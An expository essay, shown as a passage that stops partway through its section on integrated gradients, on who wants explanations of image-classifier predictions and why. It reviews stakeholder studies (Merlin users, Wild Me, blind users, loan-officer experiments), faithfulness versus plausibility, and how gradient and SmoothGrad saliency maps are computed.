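# Who needs explanations of image classifier predictions, and for what purpose

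## What counts as an explanation of a prediction, and who might want one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Phone apps use classifiers to name plants and birds, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numerical settings called parameters. A computer tunes the parameters on labelled example pictures, called training data, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Such a classifier can be very accurate and still give its users only a label and a number. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of research that tries to add some account of why the program gave a particular picture a particular label.

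### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph of a Bell's vireo, a small, plain, greyish songbird, as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers and ends with one class score for each species on its list. In an invented case with only three species, the scores are 6.0 for Bell's vireo, 4.5 for gray vireo and 2.0 for yellow warbler. A standard formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the class score for label $i$. Here the probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%, so the label is "Bell's vireo" and the model's confidence is 81%. The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with 81% confidence are right 81% of the time.

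Merlin is a bird identification app with more than a million downloads. According to eBird, an online service where birdwatchers file their sightings, Merlin's photo model learned from millions of photographs. The model draws a box around every bird it finds and gives each box a species and a score.

Anyone who holds the model can inspect every step that led to the 81%, but a full record of the arithmetic would be no use as an explanation. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) point out in *Do You See What I See?* that these networks have millions or even billions of interrelated parameters, and that the intermediate steps rarely correspond to judgments a human would make. Usually no single parameter represents a thick bill, and the calculation for every species uses the same parameters.

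Explaining a program's answers was already difficult with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These systems used hand-written symbolic rules, so they could print the chain of rules behind an answer. But *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers often struggled to read the printouts, and that specialists in the subject did not recognise the reasoning in them.

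A human expert answers the question differently. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, recorded a birder identifying a Bell's vireo from a photograph. The birder circled the legs and bill, which are thicker than a warbler's and so indicated a vireo. Faint spectacles, a broken eye ring, weak wing bars and a longish tail then pointed to Bell's. The birder added that the gray vireo, the most likely confusion, lacks the greenish wash. The birder thus located features on the bird, described what was distinctive about each, and ruled out a similar species.

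Definitions of explanation do not settle how much a computed explanation must contain. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, call an explanation the information a system provides about the cause of its output, and use "interpretation" for the understanding a person gains from it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under both definitions, the same output may explain a prediction to one person and not to another.

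### The forms an explanation can take

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, drew up mock explanations for Merlin in four forms that, to their knowledge, cover the range of methods for computer vision. Applied to the vireo, they would look like this:

- A saliency map lays a heatmap over the photograph and colours the regions that supposedly counted towards "Bell's vireo", perhaps the bill and the eye.
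- An example-based explanation shows the training photographs of Bell's vireos that the model treats as most similar to this one.
- A concept-based explanation lists named properties as evidence for or against the label: faint spectacles for, bold wing bars against.
- A prototype-based explanation boxes a part of the bird, say the wing, and sets beside it the wing from a training photograph that it resembles.

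Other papers use two more forms of explanation. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the picture that gets a different label, such as the same bird without its greenish wash, now labelled "gray vireo". A written reason is a sentence such as "This is a Bell's vireo because it has faint spectacles and a longish tail."

These forms carry different information. Pazzani and colleagues object that a heatmap shows where a feature is but not what it is, so red on the wing could refer to the wing bars, the colour or the shape. Some concept-based models name a feature but don't locate it in the picture. Explanations can also answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, separate "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and both from the coarser "Why Dog?". They find no consensus on which of these questions a saliency map is meant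 to answer. The question matters for the vireo because almost any part of the bird helps to tell it from a duck, but very little helps to tell it from a gray vireo.

All the examples so far are local explanations, each of which concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many pictures, such as which features it generally uses to identify vireos. Hinns and Martens (2025) note in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that nobody can review enough local maps to spot every recurring pattern, while global summaries often oversimplify and miss behaviour that appears only in some pictures.

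Researchers also distinguish post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for a finished model, from models that are interpretable by design. Most saliency maps are post-hoc. A concept bottleneck model is interpretable by design because it first predicts the listed properties and then computes the label from those predictions. Preece and colleagues use "post-hoc" more narrowly, only for methods that don't use the model's inner states, and count maps computed from those states as a limited form of transparency.

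### Shortcuts, faithfulness and plausibility

One reason to want an explanation is that a classifier can be right for a bad reason. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of cows. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, "grass" becomes a good predictor of "cow", and the classifier fails on a cow at the beach. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels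 all fitted the original pictures equally well, so no test on such pictures could have shown which one the network used.

Waterbirds is a standard version of the experiment for birds. Its makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another, so that 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its matching background (*ExMap*, 2024). In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a common type of network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It labelled 93.6% of the test pictures correctly overall, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they left the mismatched pictures out of training, the figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. With two possible labels, 33.4% is worse than chance, as one would expect if the network were relying on the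 background. Qwen3-VL, a newer general-purpose model, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group, even though the researchers instructed it to ignore the background.

Roder and Schweighofer found this gap by sorting the test pictures by background and counting, without needing an explanation. But that only works if someone already suspects that the classifier relies on the background, and much of the hope for saliency maps is that they will reveal a shortcut nobody thought to test for.

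Whether a map can do this depends on its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a mallard on a pond "waterbird" because of the water. A map that highlights the duck's head and bill would be plausible but unfaithful. A developer needs to see the faithful map, which highlights the pond, even though it looks wrong.

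A plausible map is easy to produce by accident. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of saliency maps for mammograms, includes a control map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one. This leaves the small spots that stand out from their surroundings. A similar map of the pond photograph would probably mark the duck, and many viewers would take it as evidence that the classifier had "looked at the bird".

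Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could tell by inspection would not need the explanation. They also regard a model's reputation for being interpretable by design as a claim that needs to be verified. Written explanations are a particular concern because a text generator that learns from human-written ones will produce convincing sentences with no guarantee that they describe the model. For example, "It has faint spectacles" may correctly describe the bird without explaining why the model assigned 81% to its prediction.

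An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because nicer-looking explanations would accompany better answers, yet the highlighting would not reflect how the model works. So an experiment in which explanations help people make better decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation may also be of no use to the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so none matches it exactly, and an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

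### Who might ask

The purpose of an explanation depends on who wants it. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same bird photographs, changing only the random starting values. Heatmaps showed that each network used just one of the two field marks that birders use to tell the species from similar ones. A developer can learn from each heatmap which mark that network used. A birdwatcher who wants to recognize the species next time needs to know both marks, and probably does not care which one a given network used.

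Tomsett and colleagues sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles. In their medical example, creators are the software company and its collaborators; operators are the medical staff who enter the patient's data and receive the output; executors make the decision; the decision subject is the patient; data subjects are the people whose records were used to train the system; and examiners are bodies such as the UK's General Medical Council. One person can hold several roles. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the executor is the doctor, who recommends a treatment and is responsible for it, or the patient, who accepts or declines it.

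Preece and colleagues, an overlapping team, group people by motive instead. Developers want explanations for testing and debugging, while theorists want to understand neural networks in general. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, want assurance about fairness and accountability. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. Borrowing a distinction from software engineering, Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists care more about whether the system is built right, while users and ethicists care more about whether it is the right system. They add that users, unlike the other groups, contribute little to the literature on explanation. Most of what that literature contains about users' needs is therefore written by people who are not users.

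Under both schemes, a good explanation for one group may be a poor one for another. Preece and colleagues expect saliency maps to be of most immediate value to developers and theorists. They worry that other readers will find the maps unintelligible or, where a map looks convincing, will read their existing beliefs into it. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, reach a similar view, though mainly with text systems in mind. They match gradient-based attribution methods, which produce many saliency maps, to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to auditors, decision-makers and the people affected. If this view is right, saliency maps, the most common way of explaining an image classifier, do not suit clinicians or patients especially well. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors ask for may also conflict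 with the simplicity end users want.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that grouping people by role conflates what they know with what they need. Doctors and patients can both count as "consumers" of a model, despite very different medical knowledge, while almost everyone involved wants to know whether the model is biased. Suresh and colleagues would describe a person's knowledge and goals separately. Their objection is fair, and any row in a table of groups is shorthand for people who differ a good deal. For image classifiers, the groups might be as follows.

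| Who asks | What they might ask | What they could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| End user, such as a birdwatcher | Is this label right? What should I look for next time? | Accept or reject the label; take a better photograph; learn the field marks |
| Clinician | Does this output rest on something I can see in the scan? | Weigh it against their own reading; justify the decision to the patient |
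| Developer | Which features does the model use, and is one of them a shortcut? | Repair the training data or the model |
| Auditor | Does the model work for acceptable reasons, and for all groups of people? | Approve it, refuse it or require changes |
| Decision subject, such as a patient | Why did I get this result, and what would have changed it? | Contest the decision; ask for a second opinion |

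These rows are hypotheses. Tomsett and colleagues developed their roles by discussing scenarios and call the result a first draft. The firmest early evidence concerns developers. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that engineers were the most common consumers of explanations in the organisations studied, ahead of end users.

Each row could fail in several ways. The group may not ask the question, or may ask it only when an interviewer brings it up. The explanation may be unfaithful and so give a wrong answer. People may also read a faithful explanation and decide no better than before. If the end-user row holds, people who see an explanation should accept more of the correct labels and reject more of the wrong ones than people who see only the label and the confidence. If the developer row holds, developers with saliency maps should find shortcuts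 that they would otherwise miss. In every row, the explanation also has to do better than simpler alternatives, such as a confidence figure or a table of how often the model errs on pictures of this kind, which might answer the question just as well.

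## What do end users want to know, and do they ask for reasons?

End users act on a classifier's label, for example by adding a bird to a list of sightings. Whether they want reasons for the label is a separate question from which form of explanation they prefer. They express much more interest in explanations when researchers ask than they show in their behaviour.

### What Merlin's users asked for

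The fullest evidence about users of a working image classifier comes from the Merlin study, for which Kim and colleagues drew their four mock explanations. In July and August 2022 they interviewed 20 Merlin users by video call, for about an hour each. They used a screening survey to pick people ranging from those who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and from those who knew nothing about AI to those who work with it daily. Nineteen used the app at least weekly. Merlin identifies birds from sound recordings as well as photographs, and the interviews covered both.

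The interview included a survey covering ten categories of question that a person might have about an AI system. Some categories concerned the whole system, such as what data it learned from and how well it performs. Others concerned a single output, such as why the system gave that label, why it didn't give another, and what it would do if the input were different. For each question, participants could tick that they knew the answer, that they were curious to know more, or both. Most or all of them ticked at least one option for every question. This total includes people who thought they already had a good idea of the answer, so it doesn't show how many wanted an explanation.

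The interviewers then asked how much effort participants would make to find out. "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way", one said, and Kim and colleagues report that ten of the 20 felt the same way. Some would read documentation if it was easy to find. One would ask the developers questions given the chance, but would not write to them. Those willing to do more were mostly AI developers or people exceptionally keen on birds.

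Three participants had little or no interest in how the app reached a particular identification, which is what a local explanation describes. One said that questions about why and why not would never have occurred to them. Another preferred not to know: "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique." Three others became more curious as the interview went on, and Kim and colleagues infer that they had not been very curious when using the app normally. An hour of questions about explanations can evidently make people more interested in them, so interviews like these can overstate users' normal interest.

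Participants were more definite when they discussed how they used Merlin. The table shows how many people the study lists under each theme. The counts include only people who raised the point, so others might have agreed if the interviewer had asked them about it.

| What participants wanted or planned to do | Number out of 20 | When they raised it |
|---|---|---|
| See how confident the app is | 8 | Before seeing any mock explanation |
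| Understand in general where it works and where it fails | 6 | Before |
| Get more detailed output, to check an identification | 4 | Before |
| Learn to identify birds better themselves | 14 | After |
| Decide when to trust an identification | 7 | After |
| Give the app better photographs or recordings | 4 | After |
| Send useful feedback to the developers | 3 | After |

The first three rows deserve more weight because these participants had not yet seen an explanation. One participant wanted a percentage, because without one they couldn't judge how correct the app was. Another, who is not among the eight, would have settled for careful wording, such as a warning that the match might not be exact, or a broader answer like "this bird is in the wren family". Several had already tested the app's limits to find a rule of thumb for when to believe Merlin. Four had played it sounds that did not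 come from birds, including their own impressions, and two had altered an input, for instance by removing the location, to see how the answer changed.

The closest request to a saliency map came from one participant, who wanted the app to mark the part of a recording where it detected each species, because several birds often sing at once. A user could then replay that part and judge whether the label was correct.

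### How they reacted to four forms of explanation

Kim and colleagues next showed each participant three real identifications by Merlin. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder could also make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each identification came with all four mock explanations. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, and they told participants that the explanations did not show how the app actually works.

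Learning was the most popular use. Participants wanted to see which features the app relied on so that they could look for them outdoors. They knew that these might differ from the features birders use, but that did not worry them much. One participant hoped the app would draw attention to marks that people had overlooked, and pointed out that birders usually learn from mentors and that not everyone has the connections to find one. But a classifier can be a poor source to learn from. A faithful explanation from either of the two bird networks that Pazzani and colleagues trained would have taught people only half of what they needed to know. Kim and colleagues suspect that people wanted to learn from Merlin because it has expertise they lack. Users of a face recognition program would have less reason to learn from it.

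Heatmaps divided opinion more than any other form of explanation. Some participants found them intuitive or attractive, and a few strongly disliked them. Ten of the 20 complained that the heatmaps they saw were too coarse to be informative, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. Three objected that a heatmap doesn't answer "why" even when it marks the right region. One asked whether a heatmap would ever lead a user to take a different photograph.

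Fourteen participants chose prototypes as a favourite. They liked seeing a box around a part of their own bird next to the matching part of a known one, and several said that birders think and teach in the same way. Concept lists were popular for similar reasons, but birders found "long beak" and "white body" too general and suggested terms such as "rump" and "wingbar". Four people found the list overwhelming or unattractive. One said, "I have no idea what any of the numbers mean?" Three participants liked the concept list partly because it ended in a total score for the label, which they read as the app's confidence. The example photographs were easy to understand, but eight people found them uninformative. Merlin already shows pictures of each species it suggests.

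Participants were reacting to mock-ups of explanations. Kim and colleagues designed the heatmaps themselves, so complaints that the maps were coarse are partly about that design. The interviews also couldn't show whether a real prototype-based model would match parts as neatly as the mock-ups did. Liking an explanation doesn't show that it helps, either. Two participants who knew the research asked whether explanations of this kind would reflect what the app actually does.

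The sample has limits too. The researchers advertised on Twitter, a birding server, and workspaces for conservation technology and their own university. A quarter of the participants they chose use, study or work with AI. All were active users, so the study left out people who had stopped trusting Merlin and deleted it. The stakes were also low, since misidentifying a bird seldom harms anyone. The study is good evidence of what such users might want, but it can't reliably show how many people want it.

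One practical suggestion was to show only the boxes at first and give details when users tap on them. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested designs like this for bird pictures, combining three forms of explanation with four ways of presenting them. In some versions, the name of a body part appears only when the user hovers over that part. Such designs avoid clutter but require users to request the details.

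### Saliency maps in everyday use

The wildlife charity Wild Me offered saliency maps in a working product for at least three years. Its platforms, the Wildbooks, help researchers recognise individual animals. A user uploads a photograph of a sea turtle, for example, and the software returns a ranked list of known turtles, each with a match score. The user can open a saliency map that marks the areas on which the match is supposedly based, and decides whether the two pictures show the same animal. This is technically image retrieval, because the software mostly compares pictures with one another instead of scoring a fixed set of labels. But the user's task is much like that of a birdwatcher who has to accept or reject a suggested species.

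For *Transparency in the Wild*, Turri, Morrison and colleagues (2024) spent five months studying how people used these features. They met the charity's staff regularly, interviewed five experienced users, and read training documents that users had written for their own teams. They also sorted a year of posts, 362 in all, from the feature request and bug report sections of the public user forum. Of these posts, 41% were about confusion over the design or how to do something, 33% requested features and 15% were about errors. Fewer than 5%, or at most 18 posts, concerned the system's transparency.

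The interviews suggest that the maps played a small part in the work, and all five interviewees confirmed matches by eye. A citizen scientist who had used the shark platform for nine years did not know the maps existed, and was unsure what one meant when the researchers showed it. A professor who identifies turtles knew about them but usually just zoomed in on the photograph. A snow leopard researcher used them as a starting point for finding shared markings, but found that they sometimes paired patterns that were different. A graduate student working on giant sea bass relied on a different display, which marks individual spots.

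The design caused some of this neglect. The button for the map referred to an "inspect" tool, the map opened in a new tab, and the platform deleted it a week or two after the match to save storage. Several forum users complained when they found a map gone, so there was some demand. The forum figure is also rough, because questions about the model's reasons could have appeared in a section that Turri and colleagues did not count. More important, these users had both photographs in front of them and years of practice comparing animals, so they could check the software's answer directly and an explanation would add little.

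Two interviewees also showed the maps to outsiders, such as local policymakers, officials and research audiences, to justify using the software and to argue that their results were valid. A plausible map can serve that purpose well even if it isn't faithful to the model.

The match scores attracted more attention and more misunderstanding. Each algorithm on the platform computes its score differently, and none of the scores is a probability, but users still tried to read them as confidence. One asked whether the highest possible score was 1. Another assumed the scale ran to 10 and wondered whether a score of about 5 meant 50% confidence. Experienced users made their own rules. The turtle professor took anything above 1 as a likely match, while the training notes for sea bass gave 2 as the threshold for a possible match and 200 as a sign of a very probable one. Merlin's users asked for such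 a number, and Wild Me's experience shows that people will use one even when they do not know what it measures.

Turri and colleagues also found that users had needs no saliency map would meet. Users could not tell in advance which pictures the software would handle badly. One discovered that an algorithm seemed unable to match photographs cropped to different proportions. The charity generally did not publish each algorithm's accuracy, so users worked it out by trial and error, and a group of snow leopard researchers ran and published a formal comparison. These users put considerable effort into finding out when the software works, and much less into finding out why it proposed a particular match.

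### Users who cannot see the picture

Blind people use apps such as Seeing AI, Lookout and TapTapSee to name or describe what is in front of their phone's camera. Lookout and TapTapSee have each passed 500,000 downloads on Android. Heatmaps over photographs, prototypes and example pictures can't explain a prediction to someone who can't see them. In *The Perceptual Gap*, Choudhury (2026) points out how little research deals with this problem. Choudhury searched four leading publication venues and found 147 papers that mentioned accessibility, AI and explanation in some form, but judged only five relevant after reading them. Five more relevant papers came from elsewhere. The search left out words such as "trust" and "uncertainty" because they returned too many results to check, so it may have missed some work.

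*The Perceptual Gap* is a position paper with a literature survey, and it draws its account of what blind users want from other people's interviews. In those interviews, users complained that the apps express uncertainty only as a single confidence value, and that questioning an answer takes a lot of time or effort. Choudhury adds that such percentages explain very little. Merlin users, by contrast, often wanted a confidence figure. A sighted birdwatcher who sees "60%" can look at the bird again, whereas a blind person who hears "60%" about a medicine bottle knows that there is a problem but may need someone else to look at the bottle.

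Written reasons are the one common form of explanation that works without sight, because a phone can speak them or send them to a braille display. The problem of plausibility is also worst for them, since a listener who can't see the picture can't compare the sentence with it. Choudhury proposes that designers consider which parts of a description a blind user could verify by touch, hearing or smell. A blind user can check the shape of a cup this way, but not its colour. What they can verify also depends on the setting, since a person may know what stands behind an object in their own kitchen but not in a street. A description that put the verifiable details first would let the listener catch at least some errors, even if it didn't explain how the classifier reached its answer.

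### Accuracy or explanation

Surveys of the general public show broad support for explanations in principle. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people read short descriptions of 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures, which came last. Few of the descriptions concerned image classification, and organising pictures is an especially low-stakes use of it, so the low rating is weak evidence about whether people want explanations for medical scans. Across the studies, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI decided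 who would receive something scarce.

In two later studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further that way when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. These were also the situations in which people most wanted an explanation. When a decision matters more, people want both accuracy and an explanation more, but they put accuracy first.

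The preference was modest. The average slider position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, so many people must have leaned the other way. One end of the slider also represented a system that was not accurate at all, which nobody could use. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", a word that may have swayed participants. Most explanations of image classifiers also do not require a choice between accuracy and explainability. A post-hoc saliency map, for example, leaves the model and its labels unchanged. Developers face the trade-off when they consider replacing a model with one that is interpretable by design, and even then, as Nussberger and colleagues note, explainability does not always reduce accuracy.

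### How often people ask for reasons, or look at them

Apart from Wild Me's forum and its users' habits, all the evidence so far is what people told researchers. Studies of what people do without prompting give much lower figures, though most of these studies don't involve images.

The best-known figure for how often users want explanations comes from *Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012), which studied everyday software that adapts itself to its user. In interviews, 21 people tended to feel that viewing an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. Then 14 people kept a diary for two weeks, and they wanted an explanation in only 7% of the entries. The study is small, old and not about image classifiers, but its participants recorded their wishes during ordinary use. For something that a person uses every day, 7% would come to about two occasions a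 month, and those might be the ones where an explanation matters.

*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure. Of 5,564 labelled reviews, 285, or 5.1%, expressed a need for explanation. The apps it names are for purposes such as navigation, credit reports, video streaming and language learning, and none is designed to classify images. In most of the 285 reviews, users wanted instructions, the reason for a missing feature or the cause of a fault, rather than an account of how the software had reached a result. Questions about a particular output, such as why a credit score had risen by ten points and then dropped by seven, belong to a category of 59 reviews, about 1% of all those labelled. That category also includes questions about design choices and the meaning of symbols.

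The 5% is also uncertain. The researchers counted only explicit requests for an explanation, yet the labellers still often disagreed. In a set of 485 reviews that two people labelled independently, one or the other found a need for explanation in 37, and both did in only 13. The 5%, the 7% and the figure from Wild Me's forum don't measure the same quantity, because diary entries, public reviews and bug reports are different occasions for complaint. All three do suggest that people seldom ask for reasons unprompted.

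People who would never write to a developer might still click on an explanation that is already on the screen. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this in an experiment where people acted as loan officers for a private lender. They decided about real loans of $10,000 for two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated as high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the results from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that roughly 80% of participants given the choice chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. The two figures may not describe the same people, because the preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), was to recruit 2,500 people and give only a quarter of them the choice about the prediction.

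Some people apparently skipped the explanation because they preferred not to know what it would show, not just out of laziness. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the prediction, yet more likely to avoid the explanation, especially after learning that it might involve race and gender. The difference was about ten percentage points in one version of the experiment, and it almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants who did see that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it, even though they might lose out by doing so. A birdwatcher has no such motive for avoiding explanations, so we can't assume the 45% applies to Merlin. It might apply better to an employee who uses a classifier to screen photographs of people and would rather not learn how it distinguishes between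 them.

For image predictions, the equivalent measurement would be a log of how often users open an optional heatmap. A pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, set up such a log. The software hid the heatmap until the radiologist clicked a button, and it recorded how often they opened it in each case, how soon, and for how long. However, a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so the clicks would show interest in where a colleague saw a suspicious area rather than in how a model works.

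Even a good log of explanation use would be hard to interpret. In interviews about AI for chest X-rays, *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that many radiologists wanted to form their own view before consulting the AI's output, with a heatmap they could switch on and off. A radiologist who works this way might leave the heatmap off whenever the AI agrees with them and still value it when the AI disagrees. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for checking whether an algorithm is fair, how often participants hovered over or clicked on explanations did not correlate with how well they understood the tool, because both curious and confused people hover.

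### Needs that users do not voice

People probably don't always ask for a reason when one would help, so a low rate of requests doesn't show that they rarely need one. In one example from the Merlin interviews, the app had labelled a marsh wren "house wren". A beginner who gets this answer sees a small brown bird and a sensible name for it, and nothing prompts them to ask why. The app reviews fit this account. In nearly half of the 285 cases, the writer was already unhappy about something else, such as an error or a missing feature, and the wish for an explanation came second. If people ask because they notice a problem, they will ask least often when mistakes are hardest to notice.

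Chan has direct evidence that people fail to recognise a useful explanation. In a second experiment, participants guessed whether an earlier borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk. They could bid money for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. Partway through, they received a private note saying that the borrower's two-year employment gap was for a training course, not the result of a dismissal. The note should have made the explanation more valuable, because the explanation would now show whether the label was based on the gap, and therefore unreliable, or on something else, in which case the note gave no reason to doubt it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the average bid fell by 25.6% instead. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only among participants to whom the experimenter had explained this reasoning.

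The registered plan for that experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), also included a group who would see the explanation only after their guess was final. Bids in that group could reflect only curiosity, so they can be compared with what people would pay for help. Most studies of demand, including the Merlin survey, cannot separate curiosity from the desire for help.

The same situation can arise with pictures. If a birdwatcher knows that the yellow on a bird's breast came from the evening light, an explanation that named the yellow breast as the main reason for the label would give them grounds to reject the label. But they would have to realize that the explanation might help before opening it, and Chan's result suggests that many people would not. The study of the fairness tool also supports this, since participants who rushed through its tutorial without opening the details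 did not already understand the tool, and several were overconfident.

Sometimes the person who needs the reason is the subject of the decision rather than the user. The loan officers who avoided explanations were protecting their bonuses or their consciences, and the borrowers suffered the consequences. Counting how often users open an explanation leaves out decision subjects.

The reply is right that people skip explanations that would help them, but this doesn't show that a saliency map would help. Chan's participants were bidding for a single plain sentence about the deciding feature, and they held a fact that could make it decisive. The beginner with the wren would get a patch of colour over a brown bird. One participant in the Merlin study did work out from the heatmap how the app had gone wrong, because the map did not highlight the white eyebrow that a marsh wren has and a house wren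 lacks. But this participant was an experienced birder who also worked with AI. To notice that the eyebrow isn't highlighted, a user must already know that it distinguishes the two wrens, and a user who knows that can identify the bird without the map.

The beginner needs a warning that the label may be wrong, without having to ask for it. A confidence figure could provide one if it were reliable and people understood it, and so could a note that marsh wrens look very similar. An unrequested explanation might even do harm. Two Merlin users raised this concern themselves, and one feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong label would lead learners to believe it and remember the wrong bird.

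## How are saliency maps computed?

A heatmap can mislead a learner partly because the display doesn't show what its colours measure. With one method, a red patch means a slight change there would move the class score a lot, while with another it means the score would fall if the patch were removed. These quantities can differ for the same picture and classifier, even when both are computed correctly.

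An invented score with two patches illustrates this. Patch 1 shows a vireo's bill, patch 2 shows its spectacles, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how clearly each feature appears. The class score is the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, so it is zero unless both features are present. The picture to be explained has $x = (2, 3)$ and a score of 6. Several methods also need a baseline, an "empty" picture for comparison, which here is $(0, 0)$ with a score of 0.

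### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The gradient of a score lists, for each input, how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps. They started from a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how strongly pixel $i$ affects the score. A neural network is not linear, but close to any one picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Each pixel has three colour values, and the map keeps the largest:

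$$M_i = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,c}} \right|$$

The method needs a model that can return gradients. It takes very little compute, because one backward pass through the network, the same operation developers use in training, gives the derivatives for all pixels.

In the example, $\partial f / \partial x_1 = x_2 = 3$ and $\partial f / \partial x_2 = x_1 = 2$, so the gradient is (3, 2). The bill gets the higher number, even though the spectacles are clearer in the picture, because any change in the bill changes the score by 3 times as much.

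A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives $(2 \times 3, 3 \times 2) = (6, 6)$. For a linear classifier, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what input $i$ adds to the score. For this score, the two products add up to 12, twice the score, so they can't be shares of it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always gets a value of 0 in the map, however much the classifier depends on it. Multiplication also copies the edges of the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper without showing anything more about the model.

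Plain gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues traced the derivative for a single pixel through a series of pictures that looked identical to a person and that the network labelled correctly throughout. The derivative still fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture, computes a map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

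In the original SmoothGrad experiments, noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Using 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. In the two-patch example, SmoothGrad would still give (3, 2) on average, because that score has no fine fluctuations to smooth away.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of $f$. If the programmer takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth and compared the maps by eye, and they acknowledged that the speckle might faithfully show what the network does. Their comparison therefore supports the claim that SmoothGrad maps are more plausible, but it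 can't show that they are more faithful.

### Integrated gradients

Gradients also fail where a score has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one input, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering the input to 0 would lower the score to 0. Similarly, if a classifier is already certain that a bird is a vireo, the gradient for the bill could be near zero.

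Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$:

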